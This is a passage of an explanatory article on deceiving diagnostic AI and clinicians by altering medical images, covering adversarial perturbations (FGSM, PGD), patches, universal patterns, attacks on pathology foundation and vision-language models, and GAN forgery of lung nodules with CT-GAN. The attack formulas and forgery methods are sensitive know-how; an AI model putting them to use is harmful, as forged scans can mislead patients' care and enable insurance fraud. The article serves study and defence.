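# Altering medical images to deceive diagnostic AI and clinicians

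## What does it mean to alter a medical image in order to deceive?

Altering a medical image in order to deceive means changing or replacing it so that its interpreter reaches a wrong diagnosis. The interpreter may be a clinician, such as a radiologist reading a chest scan or a dermatologist examining a photograph of a mole. It may also be a diagnostic AI, a trained model that takes a medical image and returns a diagnosis, a score or a marked finding. By December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 692 AI algorithms for clinical use, 531 of them for radiology, according to *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024). A model is "deceived", in a figurative sense, when it gives a wrong answer because somebody arranged the input to produce that answer.

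### The path of a chest scan

A chest CT scan uses X-rays to build a stack of cross-sections through the body. Each slice has at least 512 by 512 pixels, and each pixel records how strongly the tissue at that spot absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units (HU). A technician runs the scanner from a workstation, which sends the slices to the hospital's PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the network that stores and delivers images. The slices travel as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps such a network: a central image server, a second server that tracks orders and reports, the radiologists' computers, and links to other departments whose doctors want to see the scans.

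Chatterjee and colleagues describe how a diagnostic AI fits into this workflow at the University of Pennsylvania. Their pilot looked for fat in the liver on abdominal CT, but a chest scan could follow the same route. Once the technician marks a scan as complete, the PACS forwards it to an AI server in the cloud, where software selects and runs the suitable algorithm. Coloured overlays go back to the PACS, where the radiologist can check them against the original slices, and the measurements fill blank fields in the radiologist's report. The designers wanted the AI findings ready within ten minutes, so that the radiologist would have them when opening the scan.

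The report then goes to the treating doctor, who acts on it. The payer, the insurer or public programme that reimburses the care, comes last. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) write in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that in the United States the amount often depends on a diagnostic code, and that insurers often demand a particular test as proof before they pay. They expected insurers to begin requiring confirmation by an algorithm as well, in which case a diagnostic AI would examine the image a second time, for the payer.

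A false image could enter at almost any of these steps. Somebody could alter the file at the scanner's workstation, on its way to the image server, in storage, or on the radiologist's computer. They could also alter scans that patients sometimes carry between hospitals on a disc, or that a claimant sends to a payer. Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that hospitals find the system hard to close off because departments may keep their own archives, outside specialists view scans remotely, and the PACS has to communicate with many devices. They warn that altered or misdirected images could delay diagnosis and treatment.

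Who receives the altered scan also depends on where in the hospital's systems someone changes it. If someone changes it before it reaches the archive, the AI, the radiologist and every later reader use the altered scan, and the hospital may have no true copy to compare it with. If someone changes only the copy sent to the AI server, the radiologist still sees the real scan, along with an AI finding that may not fit it. If someone changes the scan at the radiologist's workstation, the radiologist sees the altered version after the AI has processed the real one.

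### From pixels to a decision

To a diagnostic AI, a scan is an array of numbers. The model runs these through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings come from training on images with known diagnoses, and produces a score, commonly between 0 and 1. Somebody chooses a threshold, and the software reports disease in every image that scores above it. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used a threshold of 0.5 for a model that sorts mammograms into cancer and no cancer. The Pennsylvania system applies its threshold to a physical measurement rather than a score. Its report template counts a liver as fatty if it measures below 40 HU, or more than 10 HU below the spleen, so the report for a liver at 30 HU beside a spleen at 49 HU reads "present".

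An invented example shows how people measure the quality of such a model. Nine patients have a chest scan. Four have cancer, and the model scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five without cancer score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags three of the four cancers, so its *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it flags, is 75%. It clears four of the five healthy patients, so its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 without changing the model catches the last cancer and raises sensitivity to 100%, but two healthy patients now get a false alarm and specificity falls to 60%.

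For this reason, researchers prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, four sick and five healthy patients make twenty possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If the sick patient scores higher in seventeen of them, the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. A perfect model has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. An attacker can push the AUC below 0.5, and even to 0 if every sick patient ends up scoring below every healthy one, whereas a model that had simply broken would stay around 0.5.

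In a single case, though, the alteration only has to move the score across the threshold. If a cancer patient's scan scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, lowering the score to 0.49 is enough to produce a negative result.

### Three kinds of alteration

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image's pixel values, computed to make a model err and usually too faint for a person to see. Attackers change many pixels by tiny amounts, each in the direction that moves the model's score toward the result they want. The scan looks the same to a radiologist, and it still shows a tumour in its true place and at its true size. A perturbation can therefore directly deceive only the model, though a person can still err by accepting the model's answer over what the scan shows.

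Zhou and colleagues argue that a specialist may easily catch this sort of attack, because the AI's answer no longer matches the visible content of the image. That seems right if a specialist looks at the image and it has one clear reading. But in April 2018 the FDA announced its approval of the first image-reading algorithm that can make a diagnosis without a clinician's input, in this case of diabetic eye disease. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks, so a reviewer would have little reason to object if an attacker perturbed only the doubtful cases.

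The *adversarial patch* is a cruder method that uses a visible, sticker-like pattern to push a model to a chosen answer on almost any image. It too deceives only the model. Anyone who looks at the image is likely to notice the patch, so it is most useful when no person reviews the image.

*Content manipulation* changes what a real image shows, for example by adding a nodule to a scan of a healthy lung or by covering a nodule with healthy tissue. If the forgery is good enough, it can deceive both radiologists and diagnostic AI, because even a skilled reading of the altered image leads to the wrong diagnosis.

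Good forgeries used to be hard to make. Mirsky and colleagues describe three problems with ordinary cutting and pasting. CT scanners leave distinct local patterns of noise, so a tumour from another scan may stand out. A tumour copied from elsewhere in the same scan raises suspicion because radiologists inspect each one closely. Real tumours also tend to attach to surrounding structures, which an editor has to reproduce in three dimensions. A crude edit might deceive a model but not a radiologist, while a painted lesion can convince a radiologist without moving the model's score across the threshold.

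A *synthetic image* is one that a model generates in full, and it shows no real patient. It can also deceive both software and clinicians, because nothing in the image has to contradict the diagnosis. But Zhou and colleagues observe that radiologists usually have the patient's notes and earlier scans, and an entirely different body may give the fake away. Software could make a similar check because, as Finlayson and colleagues note, retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. They have in mind a fraudster who swaps in another patient's scan, but the argument applies equally to a patient who does not exist. The check would not catch a perturbation, which leaves those individual features alone, and it would probably do little to catch a nodule painted into one corner of a lung. It also doesn't help when there is no earlier image to compare, as with a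 new patient or an insurer that receives a single file.

### Who the attacker is

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. NIST's official taxonomy (2025) uses much the same scheme. For medical images, this means asking what the attacker wants, what they know about the model, and where they can alter the image.

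Some attackers want to add signs of disease to an image, and others want to remove them. Mirsky and colleagues list motives including money, politics and revenge, with goals ranging from insurance fraud to driving a candidate out of an election, sabotaging research, and murder. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) stresses the competing interests within health care itself, where a provider may profit from a finding and a payer from its absence. Some attackers have a particular patient in mind, while others would accept any patient. Mirsky and colleagues call an attack "targeted" when it aims at a particular patient, but NIST uses the word when the attacker picks the particular wrong answer. NIST's distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears when a model can answer only "cancer" or "no cancer", because there is only one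 wrong answer to pick.

A *white-box attack* assumes full knowledge of the target model, including its internal structure and training data. Few real attackers would know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to show the worst that could happen. A *black-box attack* assumes no such knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit images and observe the model's outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical. The attacker can train a substitute model, compute a perturbation on it, and rely on *transfer*, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to fool another.

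Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. Anyone can guess that a model for lung cancer learned from chest scans and takes pixels as its input. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that attackers could know more about medical models than about those in most other fields, because developers kept adapting the same few standard networks and would have to publish their designs to win approval. Content manipulation requires no knowledge of the model if the forger can paint a convincing tumour, since a competent model should report a tumour that looks real.

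Attackers differ most in their access. An outsider has to get into the hospital's network, find the right scan and change it before anyone reads it, and may have only minutes to do so. An employee is already on the network. A provider who sends an image to a payer, or a patient who hands over a disc, doesn't need to break in, because they are entitled to submit the image. According to Finlayson and colleagues, adversarial examples are particularly dangerous because people who only submit data can steer a model's output without touching the model or the computers that run it. These people can take their time, choose which image to alter, and send it through the proper channel under the right patient's name. Encrypting the hospital's network makes an outsider's attack harder but doesn't protect against images that were altered before they arrived.

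In all these cases the attacker alters the image and leaves the model unchanged. NIST distinguishes this from *poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model before deployment.

### Where the idea came from

The basic technique is older than image-reading AI. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, described how spammers got past email filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and they modelled the contest as a game between filter and spammer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that hardly visible changes to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and coined the term "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to compute them. Biggio and Roli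 argue that many researchers date the whole field from that year and so keep rediscovering what the spam researchers already knew. The work reached medical images in 2018, when Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, used adversarial examples to stress-test models that classify skin lesions and outline regions of the brain. Finlayson and colleagues, who released the first version of their paper in April 2018, asked who might have a motive to carry out such attacks in practice. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues altered the tumours shown in medical images instead of adding faint noise.

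## How can a change nobody can see reverse an AI diagnosis?

An adversarial perturbation works because tens of thousands of tiny changes all push the model's score in the same direction. Even in the simplest kind of model, they can add up to a large shift.

### The arithmetic of a linear score

A *linear* model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results together:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

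Here x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values, w₁ to wₙ are the weights the model learned in training, and b is a constant. Brightening a pixel raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The model turns the score s into a probability of disease with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of −5 gives 0.7%, and a score of 5 gives 99.3%.

Consider a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models. It has 50,176 pixels. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, leaving aside their signs, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.02 on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). That is 1% of the whole range. The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change now raises the score, by 0.0002 on average, and together they raise it by

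50,176 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 10

The patient's score rises from −5 to about 5, which raises the reported probability of disease from 0.7% to 99.3%. Reversing all the signs would lower a sick patient's reported probability from 99.3% to 0.7%.

If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The sum of n such random terms typically grows with the square root of n. If all the weights have the same size, the score moves by about √50,176 × 0.0002 = 224 × 0.0002 = 0.045, which raises the probability from 0.67% to only 0.70%. Both images contain the same amount of noise, but the computed pattern moves the score 224 times as far.

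In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) found the same contrast in real networks. They computed perturbations against models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pathology slides, then shuffled each perturbation's values to random positions in the image. At a limit of 0.02 per pixel, one computed perturbation cut the AUC on retinal photographs from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled version cut it only to 0.85. On X-rays and slides, shuffled noise of that size made no measurable difference. A developer who tests a model only with random noise will therefore learn very little about how it behaves under attack.

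### Finding the right signs in a neural network

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But it consists largely of linear pieces, so for images very close to a given one, it behaves roughly like a weighted sum. Finlayson and colleagues give this near-linear behaviour as the usual explanation for adversarial examples. The weights come from the *gradient*, a list with one number for each pixel. Each number is how fast the model's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter.

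Gradients take little computing power to calculate. During training, developers use them to adjust the network's weights so that the error falls. An attacker with a copy of the model runs nearly the same calculation but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights, so that the error rises.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, does this in one step:

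x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The attacker runs the image x through the model f and uses a loss L to measure the output's error against the correct answer y. The attacker then computes ∇ₓL, the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each number in it, and moves each pixel by ε (epsilon) in that direction. For a linear model, this is exactly the attack in the worked example.

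Epsilon is the most that any single pixel may change. It does not limit the total change, since every pixel may change by that much. Researchers use it as an imperfect stand-in for invisibility. Bortsova and colleagues compared perturbed images with the originals and found that changes of up to 0.02, about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, were almost invisible on retinal photographs and slides but left a subtle visible pattern on chest X-rays.

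One large step can miss, because the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide as the image changes. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for a *projection*: whenever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, this operation moves it back to the limit. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, took 20 steps, each a tenth of ε. With ε at 0.02, a pixel that began at 0.300 could climb to 0.302, then 0.304, and so on up to 0.320, where the projection would hold it. If the gradient changed sign along the way, the pixel would turn back. (The full method also begins from a random point within the limit.)

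The extra steps can make an attack much more effective. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255, or one grey level, Ma and colleagues' single-step attack left a skin-cancer classifier correct on 30% of images, while PGD left it correct on only 0.4%.

Some of the most striking results use even smaller limits. Ma and colleagues cut a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 94% to 0.6% with changes limited to 0.3/255, less than a third of a grey level. But an ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the picture would erase the perturbation. Such a result shows how sensitive the model is, but not that someone who submits an image file could exploit this, unless the file stores finer gradations.

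### The 2018 experiment

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues tried these methods on three models, which detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. They based all three on well-known published systems. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising everyday photographs, which they retrained for its medical task using public images.

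The white-box attack ran 20 steps of PGD on the model itself, with ε at 0.02. The black-box attack computed the perturbations on a second, independently trained ResNet-50, then used the altered images against the first. The study also made adversarial patches. The table gives the share of images that each model classified correctly.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
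| Perturbed, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Perturbed, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

Under the white-box attack, the models misclassified every image, with an average confidence of 100%. The black-box attack was weaker on skin photographs when measured by accuracy, since more than a third were still classified correctly. But the AUC there was only 0.071, which means the attack had pushed the scores of nearly all the melanomas below those of nearly all the harmless moles.

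To make a patch, Finlayson and colleagues pasted a pattern onto training images at random positions, sizes and angles. They adjusted the pattern to raise the average probability of the wrong answer across these placements. The finished patch therefore works on images the attacker has never seen, and almost anywhere in the image. The patch can also be a physical object. An ophthalmologist could stick one to the camera lens, and every photograph would then contain it.

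Covering part of an image with a patch might by itself confuse a model. As a control, the researchers cut patches from real images, choosing the ones the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong class, and pasted these in at the same scale. The natural patches did far less damage. The 92.1% accuracy for X-rays overstates how well the model did, because the AUC fell to 0.539, little better than guessing. Accuracy probably stayed high because healthy X-rays far outnumbered those showing collapsed lungs. So neither covering part of the image nor pasting in a convincing piece of disease explains what the computed patterns did.

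Other researchers have since repeated the experiment's result on different kinds of scan. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) attacked models that detect cancer on chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. With PGD and a limit of 0.004, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms, and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI. In each case, accuracy under attack nearly equals the model's original error rate, as one would expect if the attack reversed almost every answer, including the wrong ones.

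The black-box figures from 2018 call for more caution because the attacker's substitute model had the same design as the target, had the same initial training on everyday photographs, and was then trained on the same public collection of medical images. A real outsider might have none of these advantages.

### Fooling a model the attacker has never seen

Perturbations transfer between models because separately trained models learn similar boundaries. If every possible image is a point in a space, a model's boundary separates the images it labels "disease" from those it labels "healthy". Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the boundaries of two models tend to lie closer to each other than to the images themselves. A perturbation that moves an image across one boundary will therefore often move it across the other.

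How often an attack built on a substitute model fools the target model depends on how much the two have in common. Bortsova and colleagues tested this by changing one feature at a time, using two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and dividing each collection of training images into halves. On retinal photographs, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.86 to 0.44 when the substitute had the same design and training images. The AUC fell only to 0.56 when the substitute had learned from the other half of the collection, and to 0.75 when it had learned from only half of those images. When the substitute had this smaller training set and a different design, the AUC fell only to 0.80.

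The effect of a black-box attack therefore ranges from a nearly complete reversal to a nuisance. Finlayson and colleagues tested a case very favourable to the attacker. That case may still be realistic for a product built from public images and a popular network, but their results overstate the danger to a hospital that trained an unusual network on its own private scans.

The attack's success also depended on how training began. Developers commonly take a network already trained to recognise everyday photographs from a collection called ImageNet, then retrain it on medical images. When both the target and the substitute had begun this way, the attack lowered the retinal model's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, or to 0.24 if the two had different designs. Models that had started from random settings were less affected, with AUCs of 0.44 and 0.55. The effect was similar but weaker for chest X-rays.

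In pathology, by contrast, the pretrained models held up better under attack. The AUC was 0.61 for a pair of pretrained models with the same design and 0.41 for a pair without pretraining. Bortsova and colleagues point out that pretraining had not improved the pathology models' ordinary accuracy, whereas it had helped a lot on retinal photographs and a little on X-rays. They suggest that a network which gains more from ImageNet also keeps more of what it learned there, and so has more in common with other networks pretrained on it. This would explain the pathology result, but three collections of images are too few to establish a general pattern.

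### One pattern for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker needs the image beforehand. A *universal perturbation* is a single faint pattern that works on many images. The attacker computes a pattern that raises the model's total error over a collection of example images, then adds it to new images.

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) made both tailored and universal perturbations for a ResNet-18 model (AUC 0.96) that detects tumour cells in small squares of breast tissue. Perturbations tailored to single images succeeded every time, even when no pixel could change by more than half a grey level, just enough to round to the next whole level. Changing only the fifth of the pixels with the largest gradients also worked consistently. The universal pattern, computed on tumour images from the training set, reversed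 the model's answer on 319 of 376 new tumour images (84.8%). A pathologist who read a small set of original squares and squares with tailored perturbations marked almost the same number as tumour in each group.

Foote and colleagues also looked inside the network. Before the attack, maps of the pixels that most influenced the answer highlighted the tumour cells, and a developer might reasonably have taken this as a sign that the model had learned to look in the right place. After the attack, the influence shifted away from those cells. The altered tumour images had also moved in among the healthy ones in the network's internal representation, so to the model they now resembled healthy tissue.

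Instead of adding noise, an attacker can alter the whole picture in a way that looks harmless. A photograph of a mole has no right way up, so a dermatologist would not be suspicious if it were turned by 40 degrees. But turning the photograph changes the array of numbers the model receives, and the score may change with the angle. In an *adversarial rotation*, the attacker tries many angles and keeps one that produces the wrong answer. This requires no gradient, but it gives the attacker much less control, with only one number to choose instead of 50,176. Training the model on rotated images should make the attack even harder. Finlayson and colleagues trained their retinal and skin models on images turned to any angle, but did not test rotation as an attack. On a chest X-ray, any large rotation would be obvious.

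### Are medical models easier to fool than others?

Ma and colleagues argue that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. Their white-box attacks on medical images nearly always succeeded with a limit of 1/255, whereas they write that attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. One reason they give is that medical images are full of fine biological texture, which may make the model sensitive to regions that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. The more important reason, in their view, is that developers use very large networks, designed to tell apart a thousand kinds of everyday object, for much simpler medical questions. The oversized network then fits the training images with a loss that rises steeply around them, so a small change in the wrong direction produces a large error.

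The comparison behind this argument is uneven. The figure for everyday photographs comes from targeted attacks on models with a thousand possible answers, while Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on medical models, most of which had only two. Making a model label a photograph of a cat "toaster" is harder than changing an X-ray's label from "healthy" to "not healthy", so some of the eightfold gap must come from this difference in difficulty.

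Bortsova and colleagues doubt, for a different reason, that medical systems are very easy to attack in practice. In their experiments, when the attacker did not have the target model, perturbations became visible before they became highly effective. The team also warns that comparing fields by the size of ε is risky, because the same ε can be invisible on one type of image and noticeable on another.

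Ma and colleagues concede that everyday photographs can have complex textures too. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the explanation that oversized networks are to blame. If using a big network for a simple question made it vulnerable, a harder question should make it less so. But when they asked the network to tell apart four chest conditions instead of two, the single-step attack at 0.3/255 left 3% accuracy instead of 16%. Part of this difference arose because the four-way model was less accurate to begin with and an untargeted attack had more wrong answers available, but the result still doesn't support the theory.

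Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, provide another test of whether size is to blame. They trained networks to recognise three types of kidney cancer and compared a ResNet with BiT, a related network with more parameters. They concluded that BiT was even more vulnerable, which would agree with Ma and colleagues, but their detailed figures are more mixed. At the strongest of three small limits, a combined attack called AutoAttack succeeded on 57% of images with BiT and 49% with the ResNet, while PGD succeeded on 46% with BiT and 50% with the ResNet. A third network, also large, was much harder to fool than either. So the number of parameters alone cannot be the main cause.

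Other explanations have less evidence behind them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026) repeats several from earlier papers: medical images are highly standardised, their backgrounds look alike, and there are too few labelled examples. Bortsova and colleagues found little sign that the shortage of labelled examples matters in transferred attacks. When they trained target models from scratch on a tenth of the images and built the substitute from other data, the attacks had almost no effect. One retinal model fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, though its score was already so low that it had little room to fall. Pretrained models with equally few medical images remained vulnerable, severely so on retinal photographs, which again points to shared pretraining.

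Medical models clearly fail under white-box attack, where the attacker has the model itself, but they have not yet been proven to fail more easily than comparable models for everyday photographs. Shared pretraining is the explanation best supported by experiments for why attacks transfer from one model to another, but it doesn't explain why a model is vulnerable to white-box attack.

### Do newer networks hold up better?

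The third network in the kidney-cancer study was a *vision transformer*. The models described so far are *convolutional networks*, which build an answer from small local patterns such as edges. A vision transformer divides the image into squares and weighs the relations between all of them, however far apart. On unaltered slides the two types did about equally well, with an AUC of 0.958 for the transformer and 0.960 for the ResNet. Under PGD with a limit of 0.0015, the ResNet's AUC fell to 0.429, while the transformer's fell only to 0.827. For two types of stomach cancer, the ResNet's AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.000, and the transformer was again significantly more robust.

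Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer had smaller gradients, so the same change to the pixels changed its output less. It also kept cancer types further apart in its internal representation, and attacks disturbed this separation less. They concluded that pathology products should use transformers because of this built-in protection.

That conclusion went further than the results. With a limit of 0.1, the difference almost disappeared: PGD succeeded on 61% of images with the transformer and 64% with the ResNet. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues regard such large perturbations as less relevant because a person might begin to see them. But if they measured their three small limits on a scale from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest is only 0.38 of a grey level, and rounding would erase it from an 8-bit slide image. The advantage of transformers would then be clearest for perturbations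 that an ordinary image file couldn't store. The study reports no results between 0.0015 and 0.1, the range that would matter most to an attacker.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report the opposite, that attacks transfer more readily between transformers than between convolutional networks. Across four collections of medical images, the reported success rates for transferred attacks were 84.5% to 100% with transformers and 52.8% to 95.4% with convolutional networks. However, the networks had been trained on everyday photographs and were never retrained for the medical tasks. Such a network cannot recognise a retinal disease and would get most images wrong without any attack, so its errors after an attack cannot measure the damage, and these figures do little to settle the question.

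Better evidence comes from *foundation models*, which have become the usual starting point for AI in pathology. These large networks learn from huge numbers of slides, mostly without labels, to turn an image of tissue into a list of numbers called *features*. Developers then train small classifiers on these features for particular tasks. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked the features directly by searching for one fixed pattern that would change an image's features as much as possible. As they searched, they randomly hid parts of the pattern and ignored parts of the network's attention so that the pattern would depend less on the details of one model.

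Wang and colleagues computed the pattern on the model UNI2-h, using 900 images and about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. On new images of bowel tissue, it cut the accuracy of a classifier built on that model from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to guessing among nine tissue types. The pattern also lowered accuracy on six other foundation models that weren't used to compute it. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. Two convolutional networks were also vulnerable, and the accuracy of one fell from 92.8% to 46.9% on a different collection of images. Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect, as expected from the linear example.

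Wang and colleagues think the models share a weakness because they have all learned to focus on cell nuclei. At high contrast, the pattern shows dark spots that resemble scattered nuclei and a grid that lines up with the squares into which a transformer divides its input. The attack was less effective on smooth muscle, which has a very even texture, than on other tissues.

Two things limit this attack. The pattern disrupts the features without pushing them toward a chosen result, so the wrong answers spread over all the other tissue types, which makes the attack less useful to someone who wants a particular diagnosis. It is also much stronger than the perturbations in earlier studies. The step-size formula in the preprint *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit of 20 is in grey levels out of 255. That is about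 8% of the range, or twenty times the largest change that Ma and colleagues needed. Wang and colleagues call the altered images almost indistinguishable from the originals and show them side by side, but they also mention "clear visual perturbations" on one outside collection.

*Vision-language models*, which answer written questions about images, are also vulnerable, though the measured effects in pathology are smaller. Wang and colleagues' pattern lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on one such model, CONCH, from 95.6% to 78.9%. For SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides, they computed a new pattern on the part of the system that reads the images. Its accuracy in predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps to decide the treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but its accuracy over all the diagnostic questions fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%.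 Wang and colleagues present this as proof that the damage accumulates over a whole slide. A drop of five percentage points from an already mediocre score seems better evidence that much of the damage does not reach the model's answers.

There is less evidence for general-purpose models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested its method on 100 chest X-rays, evenly divided among healthy lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity, and reports confident misdiagnoses after imperceptible changes. *When Background Matters* (2026) shows GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving wrong diagnoses on several kinds of scan. But it attributes these errors to altered text, so they don't show that changing the pixels alone would have been enough.

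Some of these models are fragile even without an attacker. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) subjected images to 40 kinds of ordinary damage, many of them typical of medical scanners, and asked vision-language models questions about the damaged images. Performance dropped by less than 20% for the specialised medical models and by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The shuffled perturbations showed that ordinary damage and computed attacks test different properties, so a model that does well here could still fail badly against PGD.

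Newer designs therefore remain vulnerable. A transformer can tolerate a tiny perturbation that would defeat a convolutional network, but no type of network in these studies withstood a larger one. Foundation models add a new difficulty because many products may be built on the same few. If a pattern computed on a public foundation model corrupts the features that a company's classifier uses, an attacker no longer needs to guess how the company trained that classifier.

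The newest attacks are also not limited to faint noise. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) adjusts only the text input that guides an image generator, until the generated X-ray leads the diagnostic model to a wrong answer. Both the generator and the diagnostic model stay unchanged. The alterations look like natural variation between X-rays, and ε no longer describes them. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images when they judged whether one disease was present, but for only 73.8% when they judged several diseases. Some of the remaining quarter may reflect ordinary inconsistency between readings, but in the rest the attack had probably changed the visible signs of disease as well as the model's answer.

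## How do generative models add or remove disease in an image?

A *generative model*, which learns from example images to produce new ones, can remove a tumour from a medical image or add one that never existed. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, leaves the tumour in the image and changes only what the diagnostic AI reports. Because a generative model changes what the image shows, it can mislead a radiologist as well as a diagnostic AI, and the forger needs no access to that AI. The forger does need example scans with and without the disease, which public research collections supply.

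Resistance to faint noise doesn't protect a diagnostic AI from a forged tumour. But unlike a gradient attack, the basic generative method doesn't optimise the image to push the target model's score across its threshold, so the forger can't be sure of the model's output without testing it.

### Two networks trained against each other

Early forgeries relied on *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which date from 2014. The *generator* G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The *discriminator* D receives either a real image x or one from the generator, and outputs the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts both networks by means of one quantity:

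V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real images a 0.9 probability of being real and generated ones 0.1, V is 2 × log 0.9, or about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives every image 0.5, V falls to 2 × log 0.5, or about −1.39. In theory, training ends at this point, when the discriminator can't distinguish fakes from real images.

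The software improves the generator by computing how each pixel of a fake affects the discriminator's output, then adjusting the generator's settings to make its fakes look more real. An attacker who uses FGSM makes a similar calculation on a diagnostic AI instead of a discriminator.

The two networks are hard to keep in balance. The generator may end up producing only a few images that the discriminator classifies as real, a failure called *mode collapse*. A basic GAN also generates scans of random patients, whereas a forger usually wants to alter a particular patient's scan. A *conditional* GAN makes this possible by taking an additional input, such as part of a real scan, that the output has to fit.

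### Refilling a small region

CT-GAN, which Mirsky and colleagues built in 2019, uses conditional GANs for *in-painting*, or filling in a missing part of an image. In training, the software cuts a small cube out of a lung scan and blanks its centre, and the generator fills the hole. The discriminator receives the blanked cube together with either the original or the completed version, so it can reject a filling that looks like lung tissue but doesn't continue the surrounding vessels.

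CT-GAN contains two such GANs, which share a design but were trained on different examples. The first was trained on cubes where the hole had always contained a large nodule, so it learned to fill any gap in lung tissue with one. The second was trained on cubes where the hole had contained only a tiny benign nodule, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy. The user adds cancer by running the first model on a healthy spot and removes it by running the second on a tumour, which is blanked out before the generator receives the cube.

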